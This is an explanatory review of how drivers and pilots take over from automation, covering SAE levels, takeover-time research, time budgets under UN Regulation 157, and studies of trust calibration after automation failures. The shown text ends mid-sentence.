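# Uncertainty, trust and handover between people and automation in driving and aviation

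## What do uncertainty, trust and handover mean in a car and on a flight deck?

Handover is the transfer of control, in either direction, between an automated system and the person who shares a task with it. It happens in cars that drive themselves part of the time, when the software reaches a situation it cannot handle and the driver has to steer again. It also happens in aircraft, where pilots leave much of the flying to automation but stay responsible for the flight. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have studied handovers with drivers and pilots, mostly in simulators. Much of their work concerns how far the person should rely on the machine at a given moment, because its performance changes with the weather, the traffic and the state of its sensors.

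A driver in slow motorway traffic is watching a video while her car steers, brakes and monitors the road. Fog thickens. The cameras pick up less contrast, the software's estimate of where the lane runs gets worse, and the car issues a takeover request, the signal that she must resume control. She has been looking at a screen for twenty minutes, and she has seconds to work out what is around her and start driving in the fog that the car could not handle.

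Suppose a turboprop crew is descending through cloud and ice is building up on the airframe. If the wing is about to stall, the pilots should lower the nose, but if the tailplane is about to stall, they should pull back. They have a decision aid, a system that diagnoses or recommends while people decide and act. It displays "wing", but the sensor readings fit "tail" almost as well. The pilots have the controls throughout, so there is no handover. They must decide how much weight to give the diagnosis, and the aid may or may not show them how uncertain that diagnosis is.

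A driver and a car, like a flight crew and an automated aid, form a human-agent team in the minimal sense that a person and an automated system depend on each other to do one task. People disagree about the separate question of whether the machine is anything like a colleague.

### Who watches the road

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International (2022), an engineering body whose chart sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (warnings and momentary help) to 5 (the car can drive under all conditions). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, and the person in the driver's seat "must constantly supervise". At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and monitors the road under set conditions, and the person has to drive only when the system requests it. According to slides from SAE International, the level depends on the driver's role,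 including whether the person has to supervise and is the backup when something goes wrong. A very capable system can therefore still be Level 2 if the person has to supervise it.

You can't tell a system's level from whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. BMW's Motorway Assistant, a Level 2 system, lets them do so at up to 130 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), but they must keep watching the traffic. BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, worked only up to 60 km/h, but its driver could read emails. The woman with the video is therefore within the rules at Level 3 but misusing the car at Level 2, where she may get no takeover request because noticing the fog was her job.

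A Good Morning America reporter who tried Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, said a request to take over came with flashing red lights, a beep that grew louder, a yank from the seat belt, and ten seconds to respond. In experiments, most drivers make some first input within a few seconds. If the driver does nothing, the car has to stop safely by itself. Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* gives this kind of requirement as one reason for the cost of Level 3, and notes that Drive Pilot has backup steering, brakes, power supply and some backup sensors.

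Hardly any private buyer can order such a car in late 2026. BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in 2024 for about €6,000 and dropped it with the 7 Series facelift in spring 2026. According to BMWBLOG, it did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C. Mercedes offered Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 95, then left it out of the facelifted S-Class and EQS. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has conceded that the system came too early. The company is developing a version for 130 km/h but has named no date. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026) reports that General Motors still plans an eyes-off system,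 first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ.

The status of Level 3 cars in China is less clear. The industry ministry conditionally approved two models in December 2025, and in Zaobao's *中国工信部司长：自动驾驶即将进入商业化推广阶段* (2026) a ministry official says in October 2026 that a second batch is in progress. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes the first two models as approved for sale. The Changan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and the BAIC Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. But an AI-generated summary at Caixin Global (2025) says Changan's 46 cars are for certified drivers only, not consumers, and a BAIC official in Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* describes the permits as part of a pilot phase. The scheme seems better described as a pilot, at least when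 it began.

Carmakers instead sell more ambitious Level 2 systems. In November 2026 German regulators approved a Mercedes system that assists the driver across a whole journey, including in dense city traffic. *Mercedes-Benz becomes first carmaker to get regulatory approval* (2026) stresses that the driver must still pay attention. Tesla owners, too, can get only the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026).

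Researchers who build an experiment around a takeover request assume a Level 3 car, or something like it, whereas a person supervising a Level 2 car may have to notice the problem unaided. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a 2025 NASA-led paper on electric aircraft, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues use the term "authority–responsibility mismatch" for cases where one agent has the authority to perform an activity and another is responsible for the outcome. The term fits Level 2 rather well. The responsible agent has the extra task of monitoring, which people tend to do badly when little happens. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes the usual pattern of automation complacency, in which supervisors watch diligently for a short time, then over-trust a well-behaved system and react more slowly when it goes wrong. Neogi and colleagues point out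 that the old Fitts report, which people cite on this point, calls humans poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general, so designers may be able to help by giving supervisors a more active role.

### The flight-deck counterparts

Pilots have used this arrangement for much longer than drivers. An autopilot holds the heading, altitude or path that the crew select, and the crew monitor it, so its nearest equivalent in a car is Level 2. The comparison is imperfect because an airliner's crew usually includes two trained people, and in cruise they often have minutes to respond, while a driver has seconds. The crew lose much of that extra time close to the ground.

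Alerting systems warn of specific problems, such as an approaching stall, rising terrain, nearby traffic or a failed component. US airworthiness rules, which Neogi and colleagues review, limit how often equipment may fail in ways that could cause the loss of the aircraft, and require an alert so that the crew can correct the problem. The rules also require equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and allow the crew to intervene. An alert is the closest thing in a cockpit to a takeover request, but many alerts leave the autopilot engaged and only inform the crew that something has changed.

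Decision aids, such as an icing aid tested with pilots in a simulator, leave both the choice and the action to the crew. There is good reason to keep people in that position, because crews sometimes face problems that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the problem.

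### Where the uncertainty comes from

System uncertainty is a system's internal indication that its readings or predictions may be wrong, or that it may be unable to continue, whether or not it reports this. In software, it is usually a probability attached to an output such as "the lane edge is here" or "the tail has ice on it", or a flag that conditions have left the permitted range. An uncertainty display is any signal the operator can see, hear or feel that indicates how uncertain the system currently is. How much the display can convey depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

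Poor sensor input is the easiest source of uncertainty to deal with, because the machine can often detect it. SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* describes how Drive Pilot switched itself off in bad weather and had water sensors in the wheel arches, partly to detect spray that might obscure its other sensors. Fog on a camera and ice on a probe are other examples of poor sensor input.

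Imperfect models are harder to deal with. Clean data can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the map is out of date, if the training examples included few overturned lorries, or if the icing aid's assumptions about how ice affects handling are wrong for the current flight. A model that is wrong about an unfamiliar case can also overestimate the certainty of its conclusion, and the display then shows high confidence in a wrong answer.

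Even with a perfect sensor and a perfect model, a system could not predict everything in an unpredictable environment. The driver in the next lane might pull out or stay in lane, and may not have decided yet. The best a system can do is assign a sensible probability to each outcome.

Operators can also be very unsure what a system will do, even when the system itself has no uncertainty. Neogi and colleagues give the example of an automated hover mode for electric aircraft that take off vertically. Designers could have it engage below a certain groundspeed, slow the aircraft at a commanded rate, or bring it to a chosen point, and some of these designs may leave the pilot less aware of the situation and checking the displays often. An explanation of what the system is about to do, and why, might help that pilot, while a confidence percentage would not help much. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues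 (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a study of uncrewed aircraft in which people complied twice as often with a route planner's proposals when they could see the reason for the new route.

### Trust and reliance

Most of this research relies on the account of trust in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A person would not need to trust the agent if the outcome were certain or they had nothing to lose.

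Reliance is the behaviour that can follow from that attitude, such as using the system, watching it less or following its advice. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. A driver who doubts her car's lane keeping may switch it on anyway because she is tired, and a pilot with full confidence in the autopilot may fly by hand for practice. In the route-planner study, compliance doubled when people saw the planner's reasons, but the earlier correlation between trust and compliance disappeared. A researcher who measured trust only by how often people followed the advice would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

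Lee and See then use three terms to describe how well trust fits the machine. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and undertrust falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system, such as lane keeping rather than the whole car, or to a particular moment.

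A small calculation shows why an accurate overall opinion is not enough. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in snow, and snow makes up 20% of driving. Its average accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%.

An operator who knows only that average will trust the aid at 88% in all weathers, which is 28 points too high in snow and 7 points too low in clear weather. Over 100 judgements the aid makes 12 errors, 8 of them in the 20 snowy cases. In Lee and See's terms, the operator's trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but it has no specificity in time and no resolution, since two very different levels of capability get the same trust.

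How much accuracy the operator loses through this mistake depends on how accurate she is without the aid. Suppose she would be right 80% of the time in any weather. If she always follows the aid, she gets 88%. If she follows it in clear weather and uses her own judgement in snow, she gets 76% + 16% = 92%. But if she would be right only 50% of the time in snow, she should keep following the aid there, even though she should trust it little. So even when her trust in the aid is calibrated, she needs to know how accurate she would be alone before she can decide whether to rely on it.

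Snow is also an easy example, because anyone can see it through the windscreen. If a misaligned radar caused the drop to 60%, the operator could not tell the good periods from the bad ones unless the system gave her some sign.

### From information to takeover, and how researchers measure it

Together, these ideas form a chain, and the experiments usually test one or two links at a time. Information about how sure the system is changes the operator's trust, and trust changes where the operator directs attention. Attention supports situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Better situation awareness leads to a better takeover. In the fog, a display of falling confidence would lower the driver's trust, so she would look up from the video, notice the lorry on her left and, when the request came, brake in her lane instead of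 swerving.

The chain from display to takeover can break at any link. A driver may trust the car less but keep watching a film, or she may stare at the display when she should be looking at the road. Information can also skip a link, since a flashing light draws the eyes whatever a person thinks of the car. An experiment that measures only the display and the takeover may find an effect without revealing the reason for it, so good studies also measure the steps in between.

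Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers mostly rely on self-report, using questionnaires such as the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, or asking participants for a single rating several times during a drive. Some infer trust from where people look or how often they intervene, but strictly speaking these behaviours indicate reliance.

Mica Endsley developed a common method for measuring situation awareness. The experimenter freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant which cars were there, how close they were and what they were about to do. This measures awareness directly but interrupts the task. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt the task, but it shows only where someone looked, not what they took in.

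Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the first deliberate control input. Studies often count an input as deliberate once it passes a threshold, such as two degrees of steering or a tenth of the brake pedal's travel. Takeover quality is how well the person then drives. The main safety measure is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if speed and course stayed the same, so a car 30 metres behind an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second has three seconds. The minimum is the shortest such time reached. Researchers also measure peak braking, sideways acceleration, drift within the lane and crashes. A fast takeover can be a poor one, as when a startled driver wrenches the wheel after one second. Studies of pilots use other measures, such as whether the crew diagnosed the problem correctly, chose the right recovery, avoided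 a stall and kept to their altitude and speed.

### Teammates or tools

Lyons and colleagues argue that some machines are becoming teammates. They compare two machines to which a pilot might entrust his life. He uses an autopilot much as he would pick a floor in a lift, because its function is rigid and he can easily verify it. He would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman. Lyons and colleagues think this difference is real and qualitative. They argue that people who cooperate closely with a machine they cannot fully predict draw on social habits that humans evolved for working in groups. They therefore recommend that designers give the machine the things that make human teams function, which are visible intentions, a shared understanding of the task, and communication offered before anyone has to ask for it.

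By contrast, Ben Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that designers should build powerful tools under human control, and that calling automation a teammate blurs who is responsible. Neogi and colleagues do not oppose teaming, but two of their points support his view. They write that a teammate must be free to act and decide independently and able to learn from what happens, to a degree that "exceeds current systems". They also note that aircraft certification rules are based throughout on the assumption that the aircraft is the tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safe operation.

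The two sides disagree partly about which test to use. Lyons and colleagues hold that the line between automation and autonomy depends on how the person sees the machine, so on their view people's experience of it matters a lot. The tool side's test is what the machine can do and who takes the blame. By that test, the Level 2 and Level 3 cars and the autopilots described here are tools. The route-planner result supports the teammate side's useful point about communication, but a tool can also display its reasons.

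The choice of word may also affect trust. Lyons and colleagues expect that treating a machine as a teammate brings out people's readiness to cooperate. If it does, people can come to trust an aid more even though its abilities haven't changed and it is still right 60% of the time in snow.

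## How long do drivers need to take back control?

In experiments, drivers take an average of two to three seconds to make their first deliberate input after a takeover request. A car has to give them longer than that, partly because some drivers are much slower and partly because the first input is only the start of regaining control.

### From the request to stable control

A woman watching a video while her car drives itself through fog hears the beep to take over. She looks up at the road, puts her tablet down, and moves her hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, she has to work out where the lane runs, what the cars around her are doing, and whether to brake or steer. Takeover time ends when she first deliberately brakes or steers. She then still has to finish the manoeuvre and settle the car in a lane at a safe speed.

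These steps overlap, and the physical ones can be slow. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and process the request, especially when their arms had to move far.

Processing a takeover request is much easier than understanding the traffic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly varies between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver can therefore be gripping the wheel before she knows whether the lane beside her is free. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues,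 2026) cites earlier evidence that hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only weakly related to a safe takeover. Even if a cabin camera and a touch sensor confirmed both, the driver might still take over unsafely.

After their first input, drivers can take several times as long as the takeover time to deal with the hazard. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 38 drivers in a simulator took from their first input until they had cleared the hazard by stopping, changing lanes or driving past it. With no other task, they took an average of about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked the left lane.

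### What makes a takeover slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. From these they collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one condition. The mean of those averages was 2.72 seconds. To isolate what affects takeover time, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison within a study | Change in average takeover time |
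|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
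| Audible or vibrating request instead of a visual one only* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers respond more slowly when the car gives them more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between being able to act quickly and having a reason to. A driver who has plenty of time can check her mirrors and adjust her seat before she takes over, and it is probably better if she does. This is why the researchers don't think designers should simply aim for the lowest possible takeover time.

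Average takeover times in the 129 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Researchers often quote this range, and Liang and colleagues repeat it in their review as evidence of how much takeover time varies. But the 19.79 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Much of the range seems to reflect what the experimenters asked people to do, and how urgently, so it shouldn't be read as a range of human ability.

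A handheld device slowed drivers in all three of Zhang and colleagues' analyses, but the size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the table. In their statistical model, which adjusts for other differences between studies, takeover takes 2.15 seconds in a typical urgent scenario and 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device. The difference is about half a second, compared with 1.33 seconds in the within-study comparisons.

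Tasks that only occupy the mind or the ears had no clear effect on takeover time. Azimi and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in how long drivers took to clear a hazard when they held a conversation, did a spoken memory task or did nothing. The type of hazard mattered much more. Both tasks left the drivers' hands and eyes free, however, so the result can't be extended to drivers who are texting.

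Age had no consistent effect either, even though some of the studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for this by driving more cautiously, taking over promptly even when they don't strictly have to, and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

Practice makes these averages hard to apply to real drivers. Participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through more than one condition. A car owner who gets a request to take over once a month may be closer to the slower first attempt. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are.

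Drivers were about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, which is one reason to think uncertainty displays might help by preparing drivers early. The entry for no request covers studies in which drivers had to respond to the event itself, as they would if a car failed without warning.

### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. The realism of the simulator did not significantly predict takeover time in the statistical model, which is mildly encouraging, but even a simulator with a moving platform involves no physical danger. Zhang and colleagues note that participants may feel less at risk than they would on a road and so have less reason to hurry. They think simulator studies may correctly identify which conditions slow drivers down even if the measured times are inaccurate.

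Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers on real roads. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, average takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis, but the road data are hard to compare with the simulator results, so the difference may not mean that people take over much faster on real roads.

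The drivers were probably very different from simulator volunteers, though. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) identifies the source as field tests of autonomous vehicles in California. California requires manufacturers to use their own employees, contractors or other appointed people for such tests, and to train them first, so these were almost certainly trained test drivers. Their job was to supervise the car and expect it to fail, whereas simulator volunteers have often been playing a game or watching a film until the request to take over arrives.

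The road, the training and the driver's task all differ in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the simulator. The manufacturers' figures also don't show that an ordinary owner would respond in about a second, and a carmaker that based its time budget on them would be taking a serious risk. A better comparison would put ordinary drivers through the same takeover, with the same secondary task, in a simulator and on a test track.

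### The slow minority

A time budget has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers at the fast end and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time in a condition correlates strongly (r = 0.82) with its standard deviation, which measures how much drivers vary. So when something raises the average, it usually delays the slowest drivers even more.

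An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed curve in which the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve. Let the mean *m* be 2.7 seconds and the standard deviation *s* be 1.5 seconds. The bell curve for the logarithm then has

variance σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = ln(1.309) ≈ 0.269, so σ ≈ 0.519

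mean μ = ln(*m*) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.993 − 0.134 = 0.859.

The median driver takes e^0.859, or about 2.4 seconds. Seven seconds is (ln 7 − 0.859)/0.519 ≈ 2.1 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. About 2% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 2% of drivers need more than 7 seconds. By the same calculation, about 7% need more than 5 seconds. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the takeover times would put only 0.2% of drivers above 7 seconds, so an engineer who ignored the skew would underestimate the share of drivers this slow by a factor of about nine.

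Now suppose the drivers are holding phones. If this raises the mean takeover time to 4.0 seconds and the standard deviation roughly in proportion, to 2.2 seconds, many more drivers fall into the slow group.

| Illustrative share of drivers who need more than | 5 s | 7 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 2.7 s, standard deviation 1.5 s | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Mean 4.0 s, standard deviation 2.2 s | 24% | 9% | 2% |

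The 5-second column matters even when the time budget is 7 seconds. If the car will hit an obstacle in 7 seconds and the driver needs 2 seconds to get around it, she has to start within 5 seconds.

These percentages are not estimates for real drivers. The meta-analysis reports a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but that measures the spread among the 520 group averages, not among individual drivers. Drivers also hurry when they have less time, so the distribution would change with the time budget. Real crashes may involve people far outside any such distribution, such as someone who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide what time budget is safe.

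### Seven seconds, ten seconds and UN Regulation 157

Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues review one study that found drivers had poor situation awareness with this time budget, and another that concluded it might not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers tested different situations and partly because they had different aims. One team looked for a budget that was safe without wasting time and found 10 seconds acceptable, while another asked older people about their preferences and found that they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

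UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping systems, gives drivers at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If they don't respond, the car must start a fallback manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. It may start the manoeuvre sooner if the car or the system has a severe failure. When the need for a handover can be predicted, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough that it could still stop before getting there.

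Experiments that give drivers 7 seconds are a harsher test than a takeover in a car that follows the regulation and is working properly, and not only because drivers have three fewer seconds. In a typical experiment, the car reaches an obstacle after 7 seconds (194 metres at 100 km/h), and a driver who does nothing crashes. Under the regulation, the car has to keep driving for 10 seconds before it begins to stop itself, so a driver who takes 11 seconds has responded too late but should not have hit anything.

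A longer warning helps drivers only if they use the extra time. A driver who has ten seconds but grabs the wheel after two, before she understands what is in front of her, doesn't benefit from the remaining time.

### Can a time budget be too long?

Liang and colleagues propose in their review that the relation between time budget and takeover outcome is an inverted U. With a very short budget, drivers overreact or crash. A longer budget gives them time to look around, and the outcome improves up to a point. Beyond that, it slowly gets worse because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm or go back to what they were doing.

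The rising side of the curve is well supported, but the falling side is more doubtful, and no one has yet measured the whole curve. Part of the fall comes from how Liang and colleagues define the outcome, which includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. They expect safety to stay high after the peak while the driver's experience gets worse. A regulator who cares mainly about crashes therefore has little reason, based on this curve, to avoid a generous time budget. The main safety concern is that drivers might learn to ignore early requests, and testing that would take weeks of use rather than a single simulator session.

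### Adaptive time budgets

If drivers and situations differ so much, a car could set the budget separately for each takeover. Liang and colleagues suggest

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The car would predict how long its driver needs to take over, based on factors such as where she is looking, whether her hands are free and how dense the traffic is. It would then add a buffer so that she could carry out the manoeuvre without rushing. Subtracting takeover times from the time budgets recommended in earlier studies gave an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

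*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment on what buffer drivers need, with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. After 30 to 60 seconds, it beeped three times and displayed a message asking the driver to take over, 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the collision and return. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task, and said after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked.

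No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, and felt less satisfied and more at risk. A harder memory task also reduced the minimum time to collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds did best on most measures. Those with less than about a second for the evasive manoeuvre itself tended to rush or overreact.

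The finding about 5 to 6 seconds is weaker evidence than it seems that extra time improves driving. Every driver had the same 7-second budget, so the buffer left after taking over depended on how quickly the driver responded. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were those who took over within 1 to 2 seconds. Extra time could have helped them drive better, but it could equally be that quick drivers are better drivers or that people respond quickly in easy situations. The experiment also couldn't show that benefits level off after 6 seconds, because hardly anyone could have had a longer buffer.

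Drivers' stated preferences are more informative. They generally asked for more than 7 seconds, and those who took longer to take over asked for more. Liang and colleagues used these answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule has an awkward drop just above 3 seconds, where a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds but one with 3.1 gets only 8.40.

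The rule matched drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But most drivers had said that 7 seconds was too short, so it was easy to improve on. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done about as well as the rule, and comparing the two would show whether adapting to the driver is worthwhile. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

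Adaptive budgets also depend on the car predicting early enough that it will need help. Liang limits the idea to planned takeovers, such as those for the end of a motorway section, roadworks or severe weather. If a vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, there is no spare time to allocate, and the car has to handle the emergency itself. Fog could lead to a planned takeover or an emergency, depending on how far ahead the car detects it.

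### The first seconds after a takeover

Giving drivers enough time to take over can't guarantee that they will drive well afterwards. Sun and colleagues are trying to predict bad takeovers while they are happening, so that the car could step in. This is difficult because the driver's state changes quickly in those seconds. An earlier model they cite used a 3-second window to distinguish good control from bad. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was only 64%.

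One approach is to simulate a driver with human limitations. The simulated driver misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are approaching fast, and acts after a delay. At the start of a takeover, the system runs many versions of this driver with different settings, compares their predicted paths with the car's actual movement, and gives more weight to the versions that fit. It then runs the simulation forward to predict whether the real driver is likely to get into danger, and keeps updating the settings as she drives.

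Sun and colleagues tested the method with 41 drivers in a simulator built around a real car's cockpit. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks that blocked its lane. Before the takeover request, the drivers had been watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading a book. The adaptive model identified more of the hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed settings, and identified them earlier. Its estimates of the drivers' limitations also correlated with eye-tracking measures, which suggests that the estimates reflected the drivers' actual state.

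The drivers were all between 20 and 35, with an average age of 23, and they faced only one type of hazard. The experiment tested the predictions but not any assistance based on them. A car that acted on such a prediction would have to correct a driver who had just responded to its takeover request, and some drivers would presumably resist the correction.

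## How does a driver's trust change with risk and failures?

Drivers trust an automated car less when conditions get dangerous or the car makes a mistake, and their trust can recover within minutes if the car then drives well. Their behaviour often changes to match, but not consistently enough to judge their trust from behaviour alone.

### The feedback loop

Lee and See describe trust as part of a loop. A driver sees how well the car performs, and this changes her trust. Her trust affects whether she uses the automation and how closely she watches it. Those choices affect how much of the car's performance she sees next, and so how her trust changes again.

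The loop can either correct a mistaken opinion or keep it going. If the woman watching a video looks up in heavy rain and sees the car drifting towards the lane marking, she'll probably trust it less, watch the road more and notice the next drift. If she never looks up, she misses the drifting and has no reason to lower her trust. Similarly, a driver who distrusts the automation and leaves it switched off never sees it drive well. Both overtrust and undertrust can therefore last a long time.

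### Rain, swerves and recovery

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured both trust and behaviour over three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes each. Their 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. The car drove itself at Level 3, and they could watch YouTube on a tablet or take over at any time. Eight times per drive, the experimenters asked participants over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

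The first drive was sunny and the automation worked well. For the second, the researchers added heavy rain and poor visibility, made the car swerve slightly towards the lane marking four times, and told participants that half their pay depended on their driving performance. (Everyone got the full amount in the end.)

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
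| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Drivers both said they trusted the car less and relied on it less, as the loop predicts.

It's harder to say what the participants were reacting to, because the rain, the swerves and the money all changed at once. The swerves are a particular problem because they were evidence about the car's competence as well as the danger, so four of them could have lowered a driver's trust whatever she thought of the weather. Every participant also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows as people use a system. That seems right for trust, but some participants may have looked at the road more in the second drive because they were bored with YouTube.

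In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half the participants and near the end for the rest. The researchers studied recovery in the early group, because those drivers had most of the drive left. Their trust fell significantly after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, it was rising again, and it kept rising over the next two ratings. These drivers watched the road more after the failure but then returned to the video, and by the end of the drive they were monitoring about as much as at the beginning.

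Trust took longer to recover than to fall, but monitoring showed no such difference. Ebinger and colleagues explain the pattern in trust through the driver's mental model, her understanding of how the system works. An unexpected failure contradicts the model at once, and she needs time to revise it before she can trust the car again. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure mental models. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, and the difference was not significant. This went against the researchers' prediction, based on the same reasoning, that a late failure would reduce trust less because drivers would understand the system better by then.

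Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures reduce trust more. One measured trust only after the interaction and found that late failures reduced it more, perhaps because they were fresh in people's memories. Another added up changes in trust during the interaction and found that early failures reduced it more. Ebinger and colleagues think the second method was biased because the session ended before people with a late failure had reported its full effect. Comparing ratings just before and just after the failure avoids both problems. But with 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from late failures reducing trust by 12 percentage points less than early ones to 19 points more.

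The researchers want to help drivers regain trust faster after a temporary failure, since a driver who is wary of a working system loses its benefits. But the drivers in this study may have regained trust too quickly. Nobody had told them why the car left its lane or whether the fault was gone, and their only evidence was several minutes without another swerve. Whether their renewed trust was calibrated depends on the cause of the fault, which they couldn't know.

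### What drivers expect beforehand

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people's initial attitudes persist once they see how a system performs. The 42 participants, all university students, watched short videos of an automated car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck or a pedestrian crossing the road. Each participant did three sessions. In each session, half the participants began with ten videos in which the car coped every time, to produce overtrust, and the other half began with ten in which it failed every time, to produce undertrust. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session, giving it an accuracy of 95%, 80% or 70%.

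Stated trust changed quickly. It averaged between 1.6 and 1.8 on a 7-point scale after ten failures, and between 3.3 and 3.9 after one more video. Over the 20 videos, people gave higher ratings when the car was more accurate. Their starting condition made no significant difference to the overall score, but it did affect their answers to the most direct statement, "I trust the automation in this situation".

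Ayoub and colleagues conclude that people learned how accurate the car was and adjusted their trust to match. There is a simpler explanation. The questionnaire asked about the situation participants had just watched, including whether the car had reacted appropriately, and ratings fell sharply after a failure and jumped back after the next success. Suppose people gave the car 5.5 whenever it coped and 2 whenever it failed. Their average would be

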